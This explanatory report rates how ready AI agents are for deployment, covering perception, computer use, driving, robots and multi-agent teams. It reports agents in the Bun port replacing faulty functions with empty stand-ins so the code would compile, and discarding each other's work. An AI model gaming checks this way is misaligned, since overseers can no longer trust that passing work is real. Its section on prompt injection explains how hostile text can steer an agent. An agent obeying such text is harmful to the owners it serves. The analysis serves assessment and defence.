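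Results were better for ordinary questions about the video. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly answered 51.4% of those about earlier events, compared with 63.4% for people who could not rewind. But it received at most 128 frames from each video, or one every 42 seconds by the end of a video of average length, so it could miss a short event such as a theft from a shop. It also responded only when somebody asked a question. StreamMind builds up its memory as it watches, so it answers faster than the same underlying model without such a memory, but it still took 27.5 seconds on average.

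Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SVUBench*, separate what a system understands from when it speaks. Their score for most tasks is

*S* = 100 × 2*U* / (*N* + *M*)

Here *N* is the number of events the system should report, *M* is the number of reports it makes, and *U* is the total credit for the events, each of which earns from 0 to 1 depending on accuracy and speed. Suppose ten events happen in ten minutes. A system that makes a report every second makes 600 reports, so even if it reports all ten events correctly and on time, it scores 100 × 20/610, or about 3. A system that makes only three reports, each earning full credit, scores 100 × 6/13, or about 46, although it misses seven events.

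The best of 17 models scored 14.55. A model can score low even when it recognizes what is happening. DeepSeek-v4.1-Flash scored 8.07 under the full rules and 63.00 when Liang and colleagues removed the penalties for bad timing and repetition. Models built for live video controlled their timing better but understood less, and they still missed 63.6% to 83.7% of the periods in which they should have spoken. Scores also fell as videos got longer. The best model's score dropped from 19.59 on videos of five to ten minutes to 7.25 on those over half an hour.

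Cui, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention*, found the same two faults when they tested models on videos of under nine minutes. General models adapted to live video talked too much, while models trained for it often stayed silent when they should have spoken. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best overall, with 46.59 out of 100. It scored 74.64 for warning of road accidents but 29.85 for helping people with everyday tasks such as packing, where it had to work out for itself when they needed help.

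Some of these weaknesses look fixable with training. Cui and colleagues trained a small model on about 13,000 examples, and its score for accident warnings rose from 41.78 to 87.59 on the measure that accepts early warnings, but its score for help with everyday tasks did not improve. A product that watches for one kind of hazard could therefore receive a higher readiness rating than an assistant that has to judge what matters.

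StreamMind resembles a level 4 system because its parts work together on full-length recordings. But nearly nine in ten alerts were missing or wrong, so it is hard to call the parts validated, and a rating of 3 to 4 seems fair. None of the three tests included GPT-6 Astra or any Claude model. Screen reading improved quickly this year, so the rating may soon need revising.

### How one misreading spreads

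An agent can perceive very well and still be unready, because small reading errors can lead to large failures. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put the usual accuracy for printed text at 98% or 99%. If that is the accuracy per character and errors are independent, a system that is 98% accurate reads an eight-character order number correctly only about 85% of the time (0.98 to the power of 8).

A misread order number usually does little harm, since the lookup finds nothing and the agent can try again. A misread amount is more dangerous. If the refund agent reads £18 as £78, it may pay £78, tell the customer to expect £78 and record £78 in the accounts. An auditor who compares the three records will find that they agree. The shop can catch the error only by comparing the amount with something the agent didn't read from the receipt, such as the original order.

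Clicking errors compound in the same way. Astra scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and at that accuracy an agent would get ten clicks in a row right about 47% of the time, although most software is easier than that test.

Agents also make memory errors on long tasks. Liang and colleagues also required models to list relevant earlier events and when they happened. Between 87.8% and 93.8% of these entries were wrong, in some cases even though the model's current answer was right. An agent that keeps only a written summary of what it saw cannot check that summary later. StreamMind stores selected frames with its notes for this reason, and the refund agent could keep the photograph of the receipt.

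### Hostile text

Some misreadings are caused deliberately. An agent receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's web page in much the same form, as text or images, and has to keep track of which is which. If a page contains words written to look like an order, the agent may obey them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. D'Oro and colleagues class it under safety, separately from misuse by the agent's own user. It is also a failure of perception, because the agent reads every word correctly but mistakes what a stranger wrote for what its owner wants.

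A reading test can't reveal this weakness, because an agent that reads small print better can also find more hostile text. The refund agent is exposed whenever it opens an email or a photograph from a customer.

The closest figures in OpenAI's announcement come from its internal benchmark for safe computer use, whose tasks OpenAI apparently chose because they provoke misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra failed 2.4% of the time, against 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. With an automatic review of the agent's actions, the rates fell to 1.8% for Astra and 4.3% for Sol. This is a large improvement by OpenAI's own measure, but the benchmark covers unwanted outcomes in general, so a buyer can't treat Astra's failure rate as the share of hostile pages it would obey.

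Even a failure rate for hostile text alone could understate the risk, because attackers can keep trying. If one hostile message in a hundred worked, a fraudster who sent a hundred different ones would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, if the attempts are independent). An agent that can move money therefore needs a limit in its payment tool even if its failure rate is low.

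## How ready are agents that act, in software and in the physical world?

A misread receipt causes harm only when an agent acts on it. The table rates three claims about agents that act in software. As before, the ratings are working judgements.

| Claim | TRL | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Calls approved tools in a fixed workflow | 8 to 9 | A monitored record of use for each new product |
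| Writes and changes code that a person reviews before it goes into use | 8 to 9 | A record of the defects that reviewers missed |
| Operates any computer application for hours without supervision | 4 to 5 | Full completion of most long tasks in a realistic simulation |

The claims differ mainly in how much the agent must work out itself. D'Oro and colleagues sort agents into five tiers by the instructions they accept. At the lowest tier, the user chooses from a few settings. At the second, the user shows the agent the desired result, and at the third, the user explains the task in ordinary language. Agents at the fourth tier can also learn from earlier attempts or corrections, and those at the fifth accept any mixture of these. A refund agent in a fixed workflow needs little more than the first tier. An assistant told to "sort out my expenses" needs the third, and the fourth once the user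 starts correcting it.

### Approved tools in a fixed workflow

In a fixed workflow, a programmer decides the order of the steps and the model fills in the details. The refund agent might always look up the order, check the date, decide, and then either pay or pass the case to an employee.

In the tests at the invented computer-parts retailer, Ritchie and colleagues sorted the models' failures by which of five abilities was lacking: using tools, planning, adapting when something goes wrong, sticking to the facts at hand, and common sense. The weaker models mostly failed at the first two. Asked for gold and platinum customers with urgent support tickets, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro entered "gold" as a customer's ID. GPT-4o found the right customers but entered "high" as the status of their tickets instead of the priority. The stronger models had largely mastered tools and planning, and failed mainly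 on common sense. For example, when a customer asking about graphics cards mentioned that the name on her account should be Sarah Kim, GPT-5 took this as a request to change the name.

A fixed workflow protects against many of an agent's simpler errors. The programmer has already planned the steps, and a well-built tool rejects "gold" as a customer ID. Code can also catch some errors that occur when a model overlooks information in its instructions. Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from August 2024 although its instructions gave the current date as September 2025. A tool limited to recent orders would have returned an error. The model still has to judge whether the customer deserves a refund, but the shop can test that one narrow decision thoroughly.

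The rating of 8 to 9 is for this narrow kind of agent. Pan and colleagues found agents like it in regular use in 2025, mostly with few steps and close human checks. The retailer's tasks were more open, and even the best model failed many of them. Newer models still struggle with open-ended business tasks. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* web page, which also covers the company's other benchmarks, lists top scores of 18.4% on revenue operations and 30.5% on insurance underwriting. Benchmark developers choose hard tasks, so these scores don't measure how agents do on ordinary office work. But the rating of 8 to 9 no longer applies once a shop lets its refund agent choose its own steps.

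### Code that people review

A coding agent reads a program, edits its files, runs the tests and submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change that somebody else can accept or reject. (Projects with many coding agents at once belong to the next tier.)

Anthropic and Google both publish figures for how much of their own code AI writes. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that AI wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May. Merged code has been accepted into the main program, so the figure excludes code that engineers discarded before then. But Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its workforce knows that product unusually well. The figure also doesn't include how much the engineers corrected or how many faults turned up later.

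Studies of developers elsewhere measure different things. A July 2026 study of 802 developers found that pull requests rose to 2.09 times their baseline. Developers can raise that number by splitting the same work into smaller requests, so it measures activity better than value. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

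If activity rises to 2.8 times its old level and releases to 1.3 times, each release now takes about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before. The increase could come from wasted work, larger releases, more experiments, or a queue of changes waiting for review, and these figures alone aren't enough to tell which. They support a high readiness level because they show that developers use these agents on real work, but a count of pull requests doesn't measure the quality of the agents' code.

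The same coding agent can look nearly ready to work alone or far from it, depending on the benchmark. Snorkel AI lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.8% on a test of command-line work, 39.3% on software tasks at the level of a senior engineer, and 16.6% on changes that span several files of an open-source program. None of these scores would justify letting it change a live payment system unsupervised.

The rating of 8 to 9 depends on the reviewer, who is part of the unit of assessment. Suppose agents raise the number of pull requests a team reviews each week from 100 to 209, while total review time stays the same. Each request then gets less than half the attention it did before. The company could still truthfully say that a person reviews every change, but hurried reviewers are likely to miss more faults. Planted faults can reveal this, as they can for the shop's approval step. If reviewers miss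 most of them, the agent needs a new rating.

### Hours at a computer without supervision

The third claim covers agents that use a computer as an office worker does, switching between email, spreadsheets, websites and specialist programs. High scores on older tests made this work look almost solved. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of short desktop tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5%, and by August 2026 the best agent in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* had reached 90.2%.

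*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, introduced a much harder test of 108 long tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original version. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task. In June 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 20.6% of the tasks, although it scored 83.5% on the short ones.

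The tasks are difficult for reasons besides their length. In one, the user asks the agent to submit an expense claim. The agent has to follow a tutorial, work out the correct amount from messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and find the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new email arrives that changes what the claim should include. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can't resolve alone, so it has to ask the user, who is simulated by a program.

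The agents in these tests could click and write code well enough, but they had trouble keeping track of the whole job. They lost track of conditions the user had set, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed instead of asking the user, and finished without checking the result. Less than 7% of their effort went to finding and fixing their own mistakes. They fully completed almost none of the longest tasks.

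Raising the limit from 150 to 500 steps increased the share of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 completed from 4.6% to 13.9%, but GPT-5.5 completed 13% at either limit. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent that fails at a task will succeed if given more time.

The test is better evidence for a readiness level than most. Two people completed each task before the developers accepted it, and the developers checked for ways to cheat and for correct answers that the scoring would reject. Still, about 90% of the tasks came from a small group of trained annotators, many of whom learned the relevant professions from tutorials and documentation. The tasks imitate professional work realistically, but an experienced professional might find parts of them odd.

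### Full completion and partial credit

Developers often quote the partial score, a much higher number for the same test. The benchmark divides each task into about 27 checkpoints on average, and the partial score is the average share of these that an agent satisfies. Epoch AI, a research institute, defines full completion as the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8% in the run where it fully completed 20.6% of the tasks.

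On tasks it didn't finish, the agent still earned about 43% of the credit on average. Completed tasks count in full, so they contribute 20.6 points to the partial score. The remaining 34.2 points come from the other 79.4% of tasks, and 34.2 divided by 79.4 is about 43%.

Partial credit helps developers distinguish an agent that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing, but it is a poor basis for a readiness level. If the refund agent passes 26 of 27 checkpoints but pays the wrong customer, it may earn about 96% of the credit even though the shop has lost the money. Partial scores also hide how hard it is to complete a whole task. An agent with an independent 94.3% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would complete only about 20.5% of its tasks.

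### Results since June

Scores have risen considerably since the benchmark came out. The table compares the original result with newer ones from Snorkel AI and Steel.dev, a website that compiles results and records who produced them.

| Agent | Source of the result | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's developers, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI's list | 44.33% | 77.67% |
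| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI's own run | 31.43% | 68.31% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on the subset of tasks that work offline | Not listed | 72.6% |

Snorkel AI, which helped support the benchmark, doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5 has two entries with the same settings. Neither figure fits a single pass through all 108 tasks. The higher one falls between 47 successes (43.52%) and 48 (44.44%). It matches 43 successes out of 97, and the lower one matches 33 out of 105, so the two runs may have covered different tasks. The benchmark's tasks and grading also changed between its June and August releases.

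Steel.dev warns that the rows in its table aren't comparable for reasons like these. It still gives the best full completion rate as 32.0%, although it lists 41.7% for Fable 5.1. A cautious reading is that the best agents now complete between a third and just under half of the tasks. The upper end of that range is roughly double the June figure from only a few months earlier.

Agents have also become faster. OpenAI reports that Astra needed about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of response times, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol needed about 75 and scored lower. People's median time across the whole benchmark is 96 minutes.

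An agent that often fails can still save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person 96 minutes, and they have to do all of it themselves whenever the agent fails. An agent that completes a share *f* of its tasks then saves an average of 96 × *f* minutes per task, minus the time spent checking. At the June rate of 20.6%, the agent saves time only if a check takes less than about 20 minutes. At 44.33%, the limit is about 43 minutes. In practice, the limit is higher if the person can keep some of a failed attempt, and lower if they have to undo damage first.

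Failed runs also cost money. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 4.7 cost an estimated $35.80 per task in the June tests. It completed 13.9% of the tasks, so each completed task cost about $258. For GPT-5.5 the figure was about $196. Simular, which helped develop the benchmark, reports that its own agent cost $15.70 per task and fully completed 28.25% of tasks, or about $56 per completed task. Costs may fall quickly if others can reproduce this result.

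All these calculations assume that somebody checks, but the claim in the first table is about unsupervised agents. For that claim, the results on short tasks support level 5 at best, because they show the parts of the job working on realistic screens. An agent that fails more than half of its long tasks has not passed the simulation that level 6 requires. Companies already sell agents that browse, manage files and operate programs, and some of these may deserve level 7 or higher for a narrower claim, such as filling in one company's order forms while an employee watches. For "any application, for hours, unsupervised", level 4 to 5 seems right for now, though at the pace of the past few months that rating may need revising soon.

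### Agents in factories

An agent in a factory may work only in software, for example by writing a report about a machine, or it may control the machine itself. Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, reviewed published work on industrial agents built on large general-purpose AI models. From 2,341 publications, they selected 88 that described a real application or implementation, in fields such as manufacturing, logistics, energy and engineering design. They placed 66 of these (75.0%) at TRL 4 to 6 and only 8 (9.1%) at TRL 7 to 9.

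Even the 9.1% may overstate how many agents are "deployed" as defined here, because it includes level 7, which covers prototypes in live trials. But the review may also miss finished products, because companies that use an agent every day have little reason to write a conference paper about it, and because the search ended in September 2025. The review is good evidence about research on industrial agents, but weaker evidence about the best agent in any particular factory.

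Henkel and colleagues also recorded the systems' purposes, which included assisting a user in 71 systems and controlling equipment or a process in 23. Planning made up 6.5% of all recorded purposes, compared with 35.6% in an earlier review of conventional industrial agents, which follow programmed rules or optimisation methods. They suggest that unreliable output may be one reason planning's share is lower. Papers commonly report agents that misuse tools or produce plans nobody can carry out. The most frequently reported limitation is that a system has worked only in a simulation, in a laboratory or at a single site.

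New agents in factories mostly advise people, while older kinds of software still take many of the actions. An agent's good record as an adviser doesn't show that it can run a machine.

### The six levels of driving

Driving is the best-documented case of AI acting in the physical world. SAE International, an engineering organisation, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5. These levels describe how the system and the person share the driving, so SAE level 4 does not correspond to TRL 4. The last column gives the readiness levels that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues assigned in 2022.

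| SAE level | How the driving is shared | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person does all the driving | 9 |
| 1 | The system either steers or controls the speed, and the person does the rest | 9 |
| 2 | The system does both, and the person watches the road constantly | 9 |
| 3 | The system drives, and the person takes over when it asks | 5 to 9, on average 7 |
| 4 | The system drives and can bring the car to safety without help, in certain conditions | 4 to 7, most often 5 |
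| 5 | The system drives anywhere a skilled person could | Up to 4 |

Level 2 raises the same problem as code review. The car steers and brakes, but it is only ready for use with an attentive driver. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues rate level 2 systems at TRL 9 because many cars on the market have them, but note that some drivers rely on them too much, with fatal consequences. When the driver stops watching, the car is operating at a higher level of automation than anyone has approved it for.

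At levels 1 to 4, a system is built for particular conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. These may include the type of road, the speed, the weather, the light and whether the company has mapped the area. The same car can have different levels in different conditions. In one example from the report, a lane-keeping system works at level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in rain or fog.

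"This is a level 4 car" is therefore incomplete without the domain where the car can drive itself, just as "our agent is at TRL 9" is incomplete without the agent's task. Level 5 supposedly has no domain limits. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues consider it poorly defined for that reason, since even skilled human drivers avoid driving in some weather.

### Waymo and the missing domain

In 2022, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues wrote that no commercial level 4 systems existed because no legal framework supported them. In the same paper, they described the driverless taxis that Waymo had been running in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. They called this service one of the greatest achievements in autonomous driving so far, but rated level 4 mostly at TRL 5.

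Both statements make some sense if they refer to different things. The rating of 5 describes level 4 driving in general, averaged over motorway lorries, car parks, shuttles and taxis, while Waymo's service covered a few carefully chosen suburbs with a limited number of vehicles. But an average is an odd choice, because the report normally rates a technology by its best performer. Based on Waymo's service in the Phoenix suburbs, the rating would have been at least 7.

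Rating each domain separately removes the conflict. The ratings below are based on the evidence in the 2022 report, except the first, which also takes account of developments since then.

| Domain | TRL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix | 8 to 9 | Members of the public have used the service since 2020 |
| Motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, with a person ready to take over | 9 | Honda received approval in Japan in 2020, though for use on a small scale |
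| Low-speed shuttles and delivery vehicles on fixed routes | 7 | Toyota carried athletes at the Tokyo Olympics, and Nuro delivered pizza in Houston |
| Parking without a driver in a specially equipped car park | 7 | Developers demonstrated it in a real car park in 2017 |
| Lorries on motorways without a driver | 7 | Developers demonstrated it on real motorways |
| Any road and weather that a skilled driver could manage | Up to 4 | Tests took place mainly in simulation |

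The lower ratings are minimums, because a technology seldom drops below a level it has reached and developers have had four more years to improve it.

The Phoenix record is now long enough for a 9, so the rating depends on what the record contains. An assessor would want the number of miles without a driver, the crashes sorted by severity, and the crash rate for human drivers on the same roads at the same times of day. A comparison with the national average would overstate the safety of a taxi that avoids snow and country lanes. The assessor should also ask how often control centre staff had to help a car, because a service that often needs remote help is less autonomous than it appears to passengers.

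Waymo has since opened in other cities, including San Francisco and Los Angeles. Each is a new domain, with its own hills, fog and driving habits. The record from Phoenix is a good reason to start a trial elsewhere, but the system should be rated no higher than level 7 at first in a new city, and should move up only on results from that city. There is more reason for caution if the company changes the sensors or the driving software at the same time.

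### Robots in warehouses, on pipelines and at home

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also rated several kinds of robot in 2022, and their charts have much in common.

| Setting | Easier task | Middle task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses and factories | Carrying goods in an area adapted for robots: 9 | Carrying goods in an ordinary factory, possibly among people: 7 to 9 | Picking up, sorting and packing goods: 5 to 8 |
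| Inspection on the ground | Inspecting pipes or tanks by remote control: 9 | Inspecting a site without an operator: 7 | Inspecting and repairing without an operator: 3 |
| Inspection from the air | Photographing structures in the open: 9 | Simple maintenance, such as cleaning a wind turbine: 7 | Skilled repairs, such as filling cracks: 2 to 3 |
| Homes | Vacuuming and other single tasks: 9 | Single tasks with varied objects, such as folding laundry: 3 | Many different chores: 1 |

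In every row, the ratings are lower when the robot has to handle objects as well as move around or look at them. A warehouse robot that carries shelves has to detect where the floor is clear, while one that picks up a bottle, a jumper and a bag of screws has to recognise each item, grip it suitably and detect if it slips.

Developers can raise the rating by making the objects more alike. A robot that takes boxes of known sizes from a shelf is much closer to regular use than one that empties a bin of mixed goods. Amazon ran a competition for the harder task from 2015 to 2017, which showed both the progress and the limits of robots at the time. Companies have since built picking systems with newer AI methods, and in 2022 these were starting to handle more varied goods in controlled settings. The range of 5 to 8 is so wide because readiness depends on how varied the objects are.

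Ground inspection by remote control is rated at level 9, but this doesn't measure the readiness of agents, because a person makes every decision. The first agent in that row is the robot that inspects a site on its own, at level 7. By 2022 such robots had worked in many real settings, including trials on oil and gas platforms and in sewers, but the main inspection companies did not yet sell them. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected flying robots for simple maintenance to rise from level 7 to level 9 within three to five years, or between 2025 and 2027. A buyer can check that forecast by asking suppliers for a year of maintenance records from a real site.

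As with driving, the ratings are best read as minimums in 2026. Carrying goods in an adapted warehouse remains at TRL 9. Picking varied goods and inspecting sites without an operator probably deserve more than their lowest values by now, but a higher rating for any product must be supported by that product's own record.

General household robots have changed the most since then. In 2025 D'Oro and colleagues described humanoid robots controlled by modern AI as the focus of several well-known product efforts, including Tesla's, but as less mature and less widely sold than agents that write code or use a computer. A rating of 1 is too low for a technology that several companies are building. About 3 to 4 seems fairer, since a developer's demonstration supports 4 at most. To reach 5, a robot would have to do a range of chores in realistic homes that its developers had not arranged, with a published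 count of what it dropped, broke or left undone.

### Why the evidence differs

A coding agent can attempt a thousand test tasks overnight on rented computers, and nobody is hurt if it fails. A driverless car has to handle rare events on real roads, and the worst events are the rarest. Suppose human drivers in a city have one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. If a driverless fleet were equally dangerous, its chance of driving *m* million miles without a fatal crash would be about *e* to the power of −*m*/100, which falls below 5% at about 300 million miles. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would therefore need six years without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal crash rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

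Few companies would leave their driving software unchanged for six years. After each important change, the earlier miles may no longer count, and under a strict switchback rule the count might never finish. Assessors therefore also look at more frequent events, such as injuries. If human drivers cause one injury per million miles, a fleet needs only about 3 million miles without an injury to support the same kind of claim. Fewer injuries make fewer deaths likely but don't prove it, because fatal crashes may have different causes.

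Software developers can also undo many mistakes. If a coding agent introduces a fault, the team can usually restore the previous version within minutes, so a company risks little by trying the agent on real work early. This is probably one reason coding agents reached wide use so soon. A collision can't be undone, so developers of self-driving cars have to gather far more evidence from simulations, test tracks and trips with a backup driver before they move to level 7.

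Hsu and colleagues' classes of action run roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest. They are a better guide to how much testing an agent needs before it meets real users than whether the agent is software or a machine. For example, if a computer-use agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, nobody can reverse it, but if a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, someone can move it.

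Ratings for driving can be lower than the technology alone would justify, because many places also require official permission. Audi presented a level 3 system for traffic jams in 2017 but had serious trouble selling it because no clear law covered it. A United Nations body later agreed on common rules for such systems, at first only up to 60 km/h, and Honda received its approval in Japan in 2020. Missing laws were also part of the reason for level 4's low rating in 2022.

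Most office agents need no such approval before they go on sale. Their developers can release them sooner, but no regulator has required those developers to count failures, and they may not publish the failures they do count. A buyer who wants an agent to make payments or delete records should ask for roughly the same information a transport authority would want: the exact version, the conditions it is built for, the number of real tasks it has done and every serious failure among them.

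## How ready are groups of agents that work together?

A business can give one job to several agents. The table shows ratings for three claims about such groups. As before, the ratings are working judgements.

| Claim | TRL | What is missing for the next level |
|---|---|---|
| One operator's agents follow a fixed plan while a person supervises | 7 | Several projects with an unchanged workflow and pass marks set in advance |
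| One operator's agents divide open-ended work among themselves | 4 to 5 | Completion of most jobs in a realistic simulation |
| Agents of different owners negotiate or trade with conflicting aims | 3 to 4 | Tests in a realistic market where some participants lie |

Readiness ratings fall as the operator gives up control. With a fixed plan, every agent's task is set in advance. In open-ended work, the agents make their own plan but all serve the same operator. When agents trade on behalf of different owners, some of them serve someone other than the operator.

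### How agents divide work and share information

Suppose a shop adds two agents to help its refund agent. One reads the customer's photographs and the other checks the account for signs of fraud. With a fixed plan, a programmer sets both agents to run before every refund decision.

Open-ended teams usually have a lead agent or work as peers. A lead agent splits the job among workers, checks their results and combines them. The workers report only to the lead. In a team of peers, the agents read one another's answers and discuss them for several rounds until they agree or vote. A lead can catch a worker's mistake before it reaches the final result, but if the lead misunderstands the job, every worker gets the wrong instructions.

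Each agent has access only to its own context, so agents have to share information through messages, which leave out details. If the photograph agent reports "sole is torn" but doesn't mention that the shoe is a different model from the one in order 4471, the refund agent may pay for the wrong shoe. Shared memory reduces this problem by letting agents write to common files or a database, where any of them can look up the details later. But one agent can overwrite another's work or record a mistake that all the others then rely on.

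### When do more agents help?

Many comparisons of teams with single agents are unfair because the team gets more computing time. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave both the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. They tested four kinds of team: teams with a lead, teams of peers, independent agents whose answers were joined together, and a hybrid in which workers had a lead but could also talk to each other. With nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks, they tested 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark.

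| Task | Single agent | Lead and workers | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Repairing software bugs | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can study a company's official filings while another reads news about regulation and a third looks at operations, and none has to wait for the others. Crafting is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before. A single agent could make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. The team of agents gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although any one of them could see both at once,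 and spent much of its budget on messages.

Across all the team designs and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, but the changes ranged from −70.0%, for independent agents at crafting, to +80.8%. That range is too wide to support a general claim that agents work better or worse in teams. A buyer should instead ask whether people could do the parts of the job at the same time without talking to each other.

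Teams also took more turns. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average and succeeded 46.6% of the time. Lead-and-worker teams needed 27.7 turns and succeeded 46.3% of the time, while teams of peers needed 26.1 and succeeded 47.7% of the time. The hybrid needed 44.3 turns and did slightly worse than either of the other team designs. Its workers had two sources of instructions, and Kim and colleagues found more coordination failures in it than in the simpler designs.

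Kim and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents tend to hurt performance when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own data include exceptions. Teams of peer agents improved results on office tasks by 5.6%, although a single agent already completed 62.9% of them. Teams with a lead agent did worse than a single agent on command-line tasks, although the single agent completed only 34.4%. The threshold comes from a statistical interaction that Kim and colleagues treat as only a directional pattern after accounting for their small sample of six benchmarks. The rule is a good reason to test a single agent first, but not to rule out a team.

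In the same study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead. These figures estimate the extra work that errors caused in the agents' logs, not how often tasks failed. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.2, from 53.4% for a single agent to 63.0% for independent agents.

Beyond a certain size, the drawbacks of adding agents to a team outweigh the benefits. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) studied agents that build applications and found that each agent used the fewest tokens (pieces of text) in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. The team's total use rose with every agent added. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. One older Google model did best with seven, and a stronger one peaked with fewer when its agents worked as peers.

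These results probably understate what teams can do in 2026. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the budget averaged only 4,800 tokens per attempt, so every message between agents used a noticeable part of it. A larger budget would leave teams more room for discussion, but it would also give a single agent more room to work, so a fair test would have to give the larger budget to both.

### Why teams fail

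Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, also found that teams often gained little over single agents. Six experts read the logs of seven popular systems on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 types of failure, in three groups:

- Design: the agents' roles are unclear, or nobody has told them when to stop.
- Misalignment between agents: they make conflicting assumptions, or one doesn't pass on or use what another needs.
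- Verification: no agent checks the result properly, or the wrong one ends the job too soon.

The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that one version of the analysis puts about 42% of failures in the design group and 37% under misalignment, which leaves about 21% for verification. The split is rough, and *Maat* (2026) notes that percentages for individual types have changed between revisions. The conference version of the study covers models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and current models may fail in different proportions.

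*Maat* proposes using ordinary code to check each handoff, for instance whether all required fields are present and whether both agents mean the same thing by a name. In the shop, the code could compare the model number in the photograph agent's report with the one in the order. This would catch the wrong shoe without relying on another AI model's judgement.

Discussion between agents is a less dependable check. Pitre, Hou and colleagues studied 3,211 failed runs in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. Isolated mistakes in the first round explained fewer failures than problems with correcting errors and reaching a decision. Many problems appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. For example, an agent might drop a correct answer because the majority disagreed. The study covered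 only failures, so it doesn't show how often discussion corrects a wrong answer. An operator can easily record each agent's answer before the discussion starts and send the case to a person if a minority view disappears without a reason.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes incidents in a live agent system where every task appeared to succeed and every monitor showed normal operation. People discovered the problems hours to months later. Even a team of agents with a long record of completed tasks therefore needs the same outcome checks as a single agent before it can reach level 9.

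Testing each agent separately doesn't show how the group will behave, either. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that a group can fail in ways its members don't, and that a new model version in one agent can change how the group behaves. Under the switchback rule, if the shop replaces the fraud agent's model, all three of its agents should return to level 7 together.

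### The Bun port

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner, who created Bun, supervised the project alone. He wanted to change languages because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days in May 2026.

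Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express each common pattern of Zig code in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, and agents then produced a second file on how long each piece of data should stay in memory. The agents used these two files as shared memory. After a trial on three files, Sumner ran about 50 workflows, with up to 64 agents at once. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote code, two reviewed it and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

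Sumner had to fix the plan several times. Within minutes of the full run starting, agents were using commands that hid or discarded each other's unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, agents told to make the program compile replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins. This is a design failure in Cemri and colleagues' terms, because the instruction didn't express what Sumner meant. He told the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

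Sumner merged the new code once it passed all of Bun's tests on six platforms. On one platform, there were over 60,000 tests containing nearly 1.4 million checks. At standard prices, the models would have cost about $165,000, or roughly 31 cents per original line, not counting Sumner's time. He thinks three engineers would have needed about a year, but this is an informed guess, not based on a comparison project. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used.

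Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. Willison (2026) checked his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and found a Bun version number that was not yet public. This fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code had used the port since June. Prisma, a company that hosts applications, reports running the port in production. Bun's developers released it to everyone in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August.

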